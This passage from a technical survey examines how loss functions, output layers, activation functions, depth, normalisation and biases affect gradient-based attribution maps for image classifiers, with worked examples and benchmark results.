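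The input gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did not. The two-input network f from the previous section shows why. At (0.2, 0.2) both slopes are 1, so gradient times input gives (0.2, 0.2). If we shift the inputs by −1 and adjust the bias to compensate, the same point becomes (−0.8, −0.8). The slopes are still 1, so gradient times input now gives (−0.8, −0.8). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changes from (0.2, 0.2) to (−0.3, −0.3), because zero now corresponds to (1, 1) in the original inputs.

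Integrated Gradients passes the input-shift test if its baseline shifts with the data. For MNIST, Kindermans and colleagues achieved this by using a black image, set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset, as the baseline. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift, the method failed even with this baseline, and the pattern appeared in the attribution map. They could insert a drawing of a cat into an attribution in a similar way.

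An attribution that fails this test depends on an unstated choice of reference. Zero means black on one scale and white on the other, so the two attributions compare the image with different references. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is reliable, since even guided backpropagation passes.

Stability tests perturb the input slightly, which may also change the output slightly. A common score, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution within a small distance of the input. A low score does not prove that the attribution is faithful, and if the network's behaviour changes near the input, the attribution should change too. In results from Kokhlikyan and colleagues, the score barely distinguished a trained Inception network from the same network with all its weights randomised. Averaged over ten images, the max-sensitivity of Integrated Gradients was 0.29 for the trained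 network and 0.32 for the randomised one.

### How far the metrics agree

If all these tests measured faithfulness, they would rank methods in roughly the same order. Rong and colleagues compared two versions of a single test, one deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and the other the lowest-ranked. With a uniform filling and retraining, the two versions' rankings of eight methods were uncorrelated (−0.01). ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. Rong and colleagues note that full agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at ordering the important ones. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found very low agreement among deletion tests without retraining.

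Chaszczewicz concludes that nobody can yet rigorously establish which saliency method is more reliable. That seems right for a general ranking of methods. Narrower conclusions are safer, such as that a given map does not depend on the class or fails to highlight a planted cause.

### Comparing different networks

Most of these tests are meant to compare attribution methods on one network. Measuring the effects of training requires comparing one method across several networks, which many scores do not allow. Weight randomisation, for example, checks a property of the method. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that because ROAR trains new networks, it indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains a particular network. DiffROAR, a variant discussed in the section on adversarial training, must deal with the same problem.

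Other scores depend on the scale of the output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts when the input is perturbed and the actual change. Doubling all of a network's logits leaves its predicted classes unchanged but quadruples the infidelity of its attributions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the infidelity of Integrated Gradients fell from 2.8 to 0.06 when they randomised only the last layer. Smaller logits, rather than better explanations, probably caused the drop.

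Deletion without retraining tests the original network, but the result depends on both the quality of the attribution and the network's tolerance of missing pixels. Suppose that deleting the top-ranked pixels lowers the accuracy of network A from 80 to 40 per cent and that of network B from 80 to 60, while deleting the same number of random pixels lowers A to 45 and B to 75. A loses more accuracy in total, but the ranking accounts for only 5 points of A's loss and 15 of B's. A fair comparison therefore needs a random ranking for each network as a control. A more thorough remedy, used by a study in the section on activation functions, is to train every network on images with deleted patches first, so that the test images resemble the training images for all of them.

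Planted features are best suited to comparing attributions between networks trained in different ways. The test measures how well an attribution locates the part of the image that determines the label, and this measure does not depend on the scale of the logits. The correct answer is also the same for every network that solves the task by using the planted feature. The networks must have similar, high accuracy, because otherwise the comparison cannot distinguish a poor explanation from a poor classifier. Attributions also vary between random seeds, so a difference between two training recipes shows an effect of training only if it exceeds the spread among several networks trained with the same recipe.

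## The loss function and the output layer

Most attribution methods explain a single logit, but cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. It therefore leaves part of every logit undetermined, and that part affects the attribution.

### What cross-entropy leaves open

Choose any function g of the input and add its value to every logit. Softmax then gives

exp(yₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(yₖ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)) = pₖ,

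so every probability stays the same, and so does the cross-entropy loss. This property is the shift invariance of softmax. The input gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of g. Since g is arbitrary, a suitable choice can give a logit any gradient at a given image.

For example, a small final layer might have two input features with the values (2, 1) and two classes with the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each feature contributes its value times its weight to a class's score. The table shows the effect of adding (0, 3) to both weight vectors.

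| | Original layer | Shifted layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two classes | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 3) and (0, 5) |
| Logits | 4 and 2 | 7 and 5 |
| Probabilities | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Contributions to the first logit | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Contributions to the second logit | (0, 2) | (0, 5) |
| Contributions to the difference | (4, −2) | (4, −2) |

Suppose the first feature comes from the object and the second from the background. The shift lowers the localisation of the first class's map from 100 to 57 per cent, although the two layers give the same probabilities for every input. Adding (−3, 0) instead would make the contributions (−2, 0), so the object would appear to count against its own class. The attribution of the difference between the two logits is (4, −2) in every version, because the shift cancels.

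Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". The gradient of one logit may reveal nothing about how the network distinguishes between classes. In practice, however, these gradients often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that this is because the exponential of a logit can act as an unnormalised probability density for images of that class. The gradient then points towards images more typical of the class, but does not necessarily show what separates that class from others.

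To test this idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. One network had an extra loss term, called score matching, that fits the logit gradients to the density of the data, and another had a term with the opposite effect. They then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. The score-matched network's gradients identified unimportant pixels better than an ordinary network's, and the oppositely trained network's gradients were the worst at this. Score matching also reduced accuracy on intact images from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent.

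Because the two networks might differ in how well they tolerate missing pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test by deleting pixels only from the ordinary network's inputs. The score-matched network's gradients identified the unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This result fits the density account, but it also suggests that a map of the image's typical content can score better on a deletion test than a map of the tested network's computation.

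### What sets the shift during training

For a linear final layer with input features a, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights of class k is (pₖ − tₖ)a, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the class weight vectors at its random initial value. Optimisers that scale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, can change the sum, but the loss does not depend on it.

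Among equivalent output layers, weight decay favours the one with the smallest weights. *A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* (2019) notes that subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weight vector gives this layer. In the example, the average is (1, 1), so the first class gets the weights (1, −1) and the contributions (2, −1), which are half those for the logit difference. With enough weight decay, a logit is therefore close to a comparison between its class and the average class.

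This may be why the problem is often mild in practice. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) modified Grad-CAM to explain a logit minus the mean of the other logits, and they report that the resulting maps matched those of standard Grad-CAM on ordinary ImageNet networks. Shift invariance means that a logit's map can be arbitrary, but how arbitrary it is depends on how the network was trained.

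### Retraining only the final layer

Gairola and colleagues measured how much the loss matters by holding everything else fixed. They took several trained backbones, meaning all of a network except its final layer, and froze their weights. One backbone came from ordinary supervised training. Three others, MoCov2, BYOL and DINO, had learned from images without labels, and CLIP had learned to match images with captions. On each backbone they trained one linear layer to classify ImageNet photographs with cross-entropy and another with binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

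loss = −Σₖ [tₖ log σ(yₖ) + (1 − tₖ) log(1 − σ(yₖ))], where σ(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y)).

Binary cross-entropy is not shift-invariant. If the first class is correct in the example above, cross-entropy is 0.13 for both layers, but binary cross-entropy rises from 2.1 to 5.0 after the shift, mainly because the second class, which is absent, now has a logit of 5.

Their main test was the grid pointing game. They arranged nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid, computed an attribution for each class's logit, and measured the share of its positive scores that fell in the correct cell. Positive scores spread evenly across the grid would give 11 per cent. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 backbones using a combination of LRP rules.

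| Training of the backbone | Cross-entropy (per cent) | Binary cross-entropy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 | 92 |
| MoCov2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |
| Supervised | 9 | 32 |

For the DINO, MoCov2, BYOL and supervised backbones, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Integrated Gradients and LIME also localised better with binary cross-entropy. The LRP maps became more concentrated on a few pixels. On single photographs, a larger share of the attribution fell inside the box around the object, especially when the object was small.

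Other results were less consistent. On conventional backbones trained without labels, gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not reliably improve. Gairola and colleagues attribute this to the noisy gradients of deep networks for gradient times input, and to a tendency of such backbones to respond to the background for Grad-CAM. With the supervised backbone, gradient times input improved from 10 to 18 per cent and Grad-CAM from 16 to 42 per cent. In deletion tests on conventional backbones, which removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, only LRP did consistently better with binary cross-entropy, while the other methods gave mixed results.

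Vision transformers also scored higher with binary cross-entropy. An LRP method that passes relevance through the attention layers gained 4 to 16 points. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, gained 0.4 to 4.8 points. The rollout gain is odd, because a new final layer cannot change the attention inside a frozen backbone. A likely cause is that Gairola and colleagues chose the grid images separately for each model, taking those it classified most confidently. Differences of a few points on this test therefore mean little, though the LRP gains were as large as 16 points.

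They conclude that training the final layer matters more than training the backbone, but their LRP results do not clearly support this. With binary cross-entropy, scores ranged from 32 per cent for the supervised backbone to 92 per cent for DINO, a wider gap than any produced by changing the loss. It is safer to conclude that both matter, and that changing the final layer takes far less computation.

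Gairola and colleagues replaced the network's single final layer with two or three layers, with mixed results. When they used B-cos layers (described in the section on networks with exact attributions), accuracy and localisation usually rose together. On the DINO backbone, for example, three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6 to 73.1 per cent and the grid score of Integrated Gradients from 70 to 89. Conventional layers also raised accuracy, but often lowered the grid score. On COCO, a dataset of photographs with several labelled objects, both kinds of layer generally improved localisation, though Grad-CAM was again an exception.

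### Which output to explain

If a logit has an arbitrary part, one can instead explain a quantity that lacks it. For two classes, the gradients of these alternative quantities are all proportional to the gradient of the logit difference. For the example, the last column gives each feature's value times the derivative with respect to that feature.

| Output explained | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
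| Logit | ∇y₁ | (4, 0) or (4, 3), depending on the shift |
| Logit difference | ∇y₁ − ∇y₂ | (4, −2) |
| Log-probability | p₂(∇y₁ − ∇y₂) | (0.48, −0.24) |
| Probability | p₁p₂(∇y₁ − ∇y₂) | (0.42, −0.21) |

With more classes, the gradient of the log-probability of class c is Σₖ pₖ(∇y_c − ∇yₖ), an average of differences between logit gradients, weighted by the probability of each class k. Multiplying it by p_c gives the gradient of the probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that, before the final ReLU, the Grad-CAM map for a probability is likewise a weighted sum of differences between the maps for the logits.

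The drawback of probabilities is that they saturate. At a probability of 0.999, the factor in front of the difference is about 0.001. This makes scores hard to compare between images, though it hardly matters within a single saliency map because software usually rescales the brightness. Saturation also affects methods that only alter the input. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Attributing the probability would make both cues look unimportant.

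Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities over logits because the gradients of probabilities capture each feature's effect on the loss and do not change when the same amount is added to every logit. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the gradient at one input and so suffer more from saturation than Integrated Gradients does.

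Experiments disagree on whether to explain logits or probabilities. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), switching from probabilities to logits worsened a score based on deleting and inserting pixels for all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. By contrast, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, which used planted patterns, found that methods that integrate gradients did better on logits, while Grad-CAM and its relatives did better on probabilities. Some of the disagreement may come from how success is measured. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that a test that tracks the class probability will favour maps computed from that probability.

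Log-odds avoid both problems. The log-odds of a class equal its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other classes' logits, so the shift cancels and the gradient does not shrink merely because the network is confident. The choice of which output to explain can reverse the sign of a feature's score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the example of a photograph in which evidence for "locomotive" can raise the raw score for "passenger car" but lowers its probability.

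Explaining a difference between logits also requires choosing which class to compare against. A wheel may be strong evidence for "car" rather than "dog" but no evidence for "car" rather than "truck". Piland and colleagues compared subtracting the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, and a smooth compromise between the two. They recommend the mean when there are many classes, because it varies least. The mean suits a general map of the class, but someone investigating why the network confuses it with another particular class should subtract that other class's logit.

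None of these choices guarantees a reliable gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but its gradient by up to mε, which can be enormous if m is large. Removing the shift determines what the attribution refers to but doesn't make the function any smoother.

### Whether better localisation means better faithfulness

Gairola and colleagues argue that binary cross-entropy helps because it is not shift-invariant. They illustrated the effect of shift invariance by building two final layers that give identical probabilities for every input. On the same grid, the LRP maps for the class "bighorn" scored 65.7 per cent with one layer and 11.9 per cent with the other. A poorly localised map of a cross-entropy logit is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image.

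The large gains from binary cross-entropy could have two causes. The new layer may rely more on features specific to the object, or both layers may use much the same evidence and only the meaning of the logit may have changed. Under binary cross-entropy, a logit is the log-odds that its class is present, so its map has a definite meaning without subtracting another logit. The final layers in the experiment had no weight decay, which left the shift common to all logits in the softmax cross-entropy layers unconstrained. Comparing maps of logit differences for both layers would help to separate the two causes, but the published comparison uses single logits.

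The grid score may also exaggerate the gain because it counts only positive contributions. In the earlier example, adding (0, −3) to both weight vectors changes the contributions to the first logit to (4, −3). The grid score is then perfect, even though the background makes a large negative contribution. Binary cross-entropy may shift the weights in a similar way because every ImageNet photograph is a negative example for 999 classes, so features common to many classes tend to receive negative weights. The mixed deletion results are another reason not to treat better localisation as evidence of greater faithfulness.

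Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, separate localisation from prediction. They copy the final part of a trained classifier, train the copy with binary cross-entropy, and use it to draw the maps, while the original softmax layer still makes the predictions. With VGG-16 and Grad-CAM, the share of ImageNet photographs with both the class and the object's location correct rose from 37.0 to 44.7 per cent. With ResNet-50 it fell slightly, from 41.1 to 40.3. Even when localisation improves, the maps explain the copy rather than the original classifier, so they are faithful to the original only if both rely on the same evidence.

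A faithful attribution map may have to include the background. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, examined a network trained with cross-entropy to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs that always showed each kind in its usual habitat. They mapped the difference between the class scores, which a shift common to both scores cannot affect, and found that 46 per cent of the attribution fell on the background. When the birds appeared in the opposite habitat, accuracy dropped from 98.7 to 41.7 per cent. A map confined to the bird would have scored higher on localisation but hidden the cause of these errors.

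## Activation functions, depth and normalisation

Changing the final layer alone can alter an attribution, but most of a network's computation happens in earlier layers, whose effect is easiest to see in the texture of attribution maps. Input gradients of deep ReLU networks usually look grainy, with positive and negative scores scattered across neighbouring pixels and parts of the image that seem irrelevant. One cause is that stacked ReLUs can make a function's slope change sign many times within a small range of inputs.

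### How depth multiplies changes of slope

Two ReLUs are enough to build the tent function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

The tent function T rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 2 between x = 0 and x = ½, then falls back to 0 with a slope of −2 between ½ and 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives T(T(x)), which has two tents because the inner function covers the interval from 0 to 1 twice. The slopes multiply by the chain rule, giving 4 and −4. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces and their steepness. Five copies, with ten hidden neurons in all, give 32 linear pieces with slopes of 32 and −32, so the sign of the gradient flips every 1/32. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 31 neurons to represent the same function, since each ReLU adds at most one bend.

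The five-fold tent has a value of 0.40 and a slope of −32 at x = 0.30, and a value of 0.24 and a slope of 32 at x = 0.32. Gradient times input therefore jumps from −9.6 to 10.24. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.40 and 0.24, because with a single input it equals the change in output from the baseline. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 averages the gradient over several linear pieces and gives almost zero at both points. The gradient is correct at both points, but it describes the function only over a range narrower than 1/32.

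### Shattered gradients

These weights were picked by hand, and a trained network need not behave this way. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with random weights in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. Each network had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and the researchers computed its slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope is a sum of the weights of the active neurons, so it changes by one small weight whenever the input crosses a neuron's threshold. It drifts like a random walk, and neighbouring inputs have similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

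The explanation starts from the fact that a gradient in a ReLU network is a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every neuron along it is active. With independent random weights of mean zero, two different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. Over L layers, a share of (½)^L of the paths is then active for one input and (¼)^L for both, which gives

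correlation = (¼)^L / (½)^L = 1/2^L.

That is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one in ten million for 24.

Skip connections slow this decay because they add a route that is open for every input. With skip connections alone, the correlation becomes (¾)^L, which is still exponential. Adding batch normalisation makes the decay much slower. It shifts and rescales each neuron's values to a mean of zero and a variance of one over the current batch of examples, and usually then applies a learned scale and shift. If a factor β also scales down what each layer adds to the skip connection, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1, while a plain network of that depth has practically none.

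In plain networks without batch normalisation, neurons in the fiftieth layer tended to be active for all inputs or for none, and a neuron that is always active is effectively linear. Batch normalisation made most of them active for half of the inputs, which uses the ReLUs more fully but also breaks up the gradient.

All of this concerns networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, and they aimed to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, not why saliency maps are noisy. Measurements on trained networks are needed to determine whether the roughness persists.

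### Sharp transitions and smoothed activations

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, made such measurements. They treat a saliency map as a signal and split it into spatial frequencies, where a high frequency means a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is

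EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω.

Expected frequency is higher for grainy maps than for smooth ones. It is computed from the ranks of the scores, so the overall size of the gradient does not affect it.

Their main theorem links this spectrum to a second one, which describes how abruptly the network's output changes with pixel values. For inputs whose neighbouring features are strongly correlated, as in photographs, the high-frequency ends of the two spectra are proportional. Suppose, for example, that a network applied the five-fold tent function to each pixel and added up the results. Two neighbouring pixels with the values 0.30 and 0.32 look the same to a person, but they would receive slopes of −32 and 32. Sharp transitions in the function would therefore appear as pixel-to-pixel noise in the map. The proof relies on kernel methods, an idealised description of very wide networks, so the experiments matter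 more than the theorem.

To vary the sharpness, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoothed version called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz)).

The parameter β sets how sharply SoftPlus bends, and the function approaches ReLU as β grows. The experiments used small convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalisation, trained on four image datasets with ten seeds each. Expected frequency rose with β on all four datasets.

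Mehrpanah and colleagues also used expected frequency to assess attribution methods that smooth the map after training. SmoothGrad, for example, gives the gradient of a blurred function rather than of the network. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the two functions, summed over the data. The blurred function is usually known only implicitly, so they report how much a method changes the expected frequency. The table gives results on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with values multiplied by 10,000.

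| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Smoothed (β = 0.9): expected frequency | Smoothed: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The plain gradient of the smoothed network is less grainy than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and it is the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions. Both are good reasons to smooth during training rather than afterwards. The gap in expected frequency is a crude measure, because two maps can have the same expected frequency and highlight different objects. For example, guided backpropagation has zero gap in the smoothed network, probably only because the software modifies ReLUs and that network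 has none.

To keep the main comparison fair, the networks all stopped training at a modest 60 per cent validation accuracy on Imagenette. When they trained for longer, the smoother networks, which had produced the smoother maps, ended with lower accuracy, and the relation between smoothness and spectrum became less clear. The theory's prediction also failed for a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, whose gradients had a slightly lower expected frequency with ReLU (0.239) than with GELU (0.248), a smooth activation function common in transformers. The next section, which covers curvature, also discusses using smooth activations to protect explanations against attacks.

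Other design choices had effects that the theory of shattered gradients does not predict. Depth made little difference to the spectrum of trained networks, and skip connections changed it only slightly. Batch normalisation generally added a lot of high-frequency content.

### Irrelevant features and other sources of noise

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the noise instead originates in the forward pass, because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. If a patch of background gives a neuron a positive pre-activation, ReLU lets it through, and the gradient at that patch is usually nonzero. To show this, they replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class and hardly changed accuracy, but the trained network's saliency maps still gave it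 scores.

They concluded that saliency maps can be inaccurate. But a nonzero gradient means that the output does respond to the patch, and a network can respond to a patch that is irrelevant to its task. In the version of the experiment used to compare methods, every image had the same patch, so the network could not learn how to respond if the patch changed. The experiment is better evidence that networks fail to discard useless inputs than that gradients measure the effect of those inputs incorrectly.

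In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues blanked out activations in intermediate layers for 100 images and recorded the difference between the correct class's logit and the next highest. Blanking the object reduced this difference more than blanking the background did. The feature maps still seemed to respond to both about equally often, though the researchers judged this by eye and did not quantify it. They also saw small background gradients in the upper layers grow as backpropagation multiplied them on the way back to the pixels.

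RectGrad lets the gradient through a neuron only if the neuron's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. The method equals guided backpropagation times the input when the threshold is zero and negative scores are removed at the end. In a remove-and-retrain test, the area under the accuracy curve (smaller is better) was 0.5385 for RectGrad, 0.5408 for gradient times input and 0.5562 for a random ranking. RectGrad's lead over gradient times input is too small to be strong evidence that it is the better method.

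Sharp transitions in the activation function explain the fine grain of the noise better than Kim and colleagues' account does. SoftPlus never blocks a feature completely, so if noise came only from features that pass forward, smoothing the activation should not reduce it, but it roughly halved the expected frequency. However, expected frequency does not measure where the scores fall, and a smooth map could still cover the background. Kim and colleagues' account remains plausible as an explanation of those background scores.

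Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) traced one kind of noise, a checkerboard pattern, to convolutions with a stride of 2 rather than to ReLU. These convolutions move two pixels at a time to shrink the image, so neighbouring pixels meet different weights. With a 2 by 2 filter containing three weights of 1 and one of −1, one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 even if the image is uniform. Herdt and colleagues replaced most of these layers with bilinear downsampling between two ordinary convolutions, and trained the replacements to imitate the originals. ResNet-50 lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet, and the maps, computed at hidden layers, became smoother. DeepLIFT's insertion score, from a test that adds the highest-ranked pixels first, improved by 2 per cent on average, but its deletion score got 12 per cent worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network gives some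 pixels more weight than others. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately described the original network, and removing it changed the network being explained.

### Comparing architectures by deleting one patch

Graininess is not the same as unfaithfulness, so the effect of architecture needs a test that works across networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, devised one called the in-domain single-deletion score. It divides an image into 16 patches, replaces one patch at a time with zeros, and records how far the logit of the correct class falls. It then adds up the attribution inside each patch and compares the two rankings:

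score = average over images of r(attribution per patch, fall in logit per patch),

where r is the rank correlation. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Because only the order counts, doubling a network's logits does not affect the score.

Before the test, they fine-tuned every network for 30 passes through ImageNet, with one random patch deleted from half of the images, so that images with a missing patch would resemble the training data. This avoids two of the problems with remove-and-retrain tests. The mask could not reveal the class, because the choice of patch did not depend on the image, and they could use the same fine-tuned network for all attribution methods. Fine-tuning barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy (76.1 per cent before and 76.9 after), but on images without their most important patch it raised accuracy from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent. The fine-tuned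 network also remained close to the original. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.13 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods, counting variants separately. The table gives some of the scores on ResNet-50.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of uniform noise | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 |
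| RISE (random masks, outputs only) | 0.131 |
| Input gradient, absolute values | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, absolute values | 0.111 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 |

No general method scored above about 0.25, though two networks built to be explainable did, B-cos (0.31) and BagNet (0.80). These low scores depend on what counts as the right answer. The reference is the effect of removing one patch, so occlusion with the same patches would score exactly 1. In the two-sensor example from the first section, removing either input alone at (1, 1) changes nothing, so the equal shares that Integrated Gradients assigns would get no credit. The general methods may therefore score low partly because they measure something other than the effect of removing one patch, rather than because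 they are wrong.

Signed scores did better than absolute ones for the best methods, which seems to contradict the success of squared gradients in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the sign matters when little of the image is missing, and the magnitude matters when most of it is missing. They checked this with an ordinary deletion test, which removes more and more of the image. Absolute values did better when they computed the attribution only once, at the start. When they recomputed it after every deletion, signed versions of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did best.

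They then compared architectures, counting a change as an improvement if most methods scored higher. Accuracies in the table are those after fine-tuning.

| Network | Accuracy (per cent) | Scores compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.92 | reference |
| ResNet-18 | 70.55 | higher |
| ResNet-101 | 77.90 | lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.78 | lower still |
| ResNet-50 with wider layers | 78.47 | lower |
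| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.14 | higher for every method |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or biases | 73.28 | higher still for almost every method |
| VGG-16 | 72.07 | higher |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 82.74 | lower |

Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the scores of almost every method. This goes against Lerma and Lucas's general preference for probabilities, but the score is based on falls in the logit, so it favours attributions of the logit. The effects of depth, batch normalisation, biases and softmax also appeared in the VGG family, so they are not unique to ResNets.

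Across the networks, the best attribution score tended to fall as accuracy rose. Extra depth lowered the score more for a given gain in accuracy than extra width did. Hesse and colleagues regard this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The lower scores may also arise partly because some networks depend less on any single patch. Deleting the most damaging patch lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points in ResNet-18 and about 26 in VGG-16, but by only 21 in ResNet-152 and 18 in the vision transformer. If a network depends little on any single patch, deleting each of the 16 patches in turn probably lowers its logit by small and similar amounts, whose order is harder to predict with any method.

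It is also unclear how much of the result is due to chance, because each architecture is represented by only one full training run. Five fine-tuning runs with different seeds gave almost identical scores, but they all started from the same pretrained ResNet-50. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that batch normalisation adds high frequencies to the gradient, which gives some independent support for the direction of the batch normalisation result. Their work does not similarly support the effect of depth, since depth barely changed their spectra, although the two studies measured different properties.

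### Networks without biases

Removing the biases has a mathematical justification, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, had worked out earlier. Multiply the input of a layer without biases by a positive number α. The weighted sums grow by the factor α, and ReLU preserves the factor because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Max pooling and average pooling preserve it too. The whole network F therefore satisfies

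F(αx) = αF(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ = F(x),

so gradient times input adds up exactly to the output. It also equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Scaling the input does not change which neurons are active, so the gradient is the same all the way from zero to x, and averaging it along the path changes nothing. One backward pass then replaces the usual 20 to 300. A bias breaks the argument, because αwx + b is not α(wx + b).

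On ImageNet, training without biases lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring) from 90.44 to 90.25 per cent for VGG-16 and from 92.56 to 91.12 per cent for a ResNet-50. Gradient times input differed from Integrated Gradients by 94 per cent on average in the ordinary ResNet-50, and by zero, to the precision reported, in the version without biases. Without biases, changing the contrast of the normalised image only multiplies all logits by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. However, the output for a zero input is always zero, and zero becomes the baseline whether or not it suits the data.

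Attributions that add up exactly to the output can still divide the credit between inputs in a way that isn't sensible. A ReLU network without biases cannot reproduce the two-sensor function, which levels off at 1, because doubling the network's input must double its output. For inputs that are not negative, it can instead compute max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), which matches the two-sensor function at all four combinations of 0 and 1. Gradient times input gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.9) and (0, 1) at (0.9, 1). Both attributions add up to the output of 1, but a small change in the input has moved all the credit from one sensor to the other.

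Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, doubted that completeness matters much in practice. She gradually reduced the biases of a trained ResNet-50 to zero while training it to match its original outputs, and the network kept more than 99 per cent of its performance. For a photograph of a gazelle, the attributions in every layer now added up to the logit of 20.2, whereas in the original network the sums varied widely and were often negative. Signed maps became more accurate, but unsigned maps hardly improved, and the best explanations, which came from the top layers, did not improve at all. Her test removed the lowest-ranked parts of the image until the predicted class changed, so correct signs did not improve the score. They do in the 2024 benchmark, which may be why removing biases looked more useful there.

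Grabska-Barwińska's work also helps explain the effect of batch normalisation. At test time, the layer subtracts a stored mean and adds a learned shift, which act as a bias. When she set all biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers without retraining, the networks whose accuracy collapsed all used batch normalisation. Removing batch normalisation therefore also removes most of a network's effective biases, so the benchmark cannot fully separate the effect of normalisation from that of the biases.

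### Activation functions in genomics

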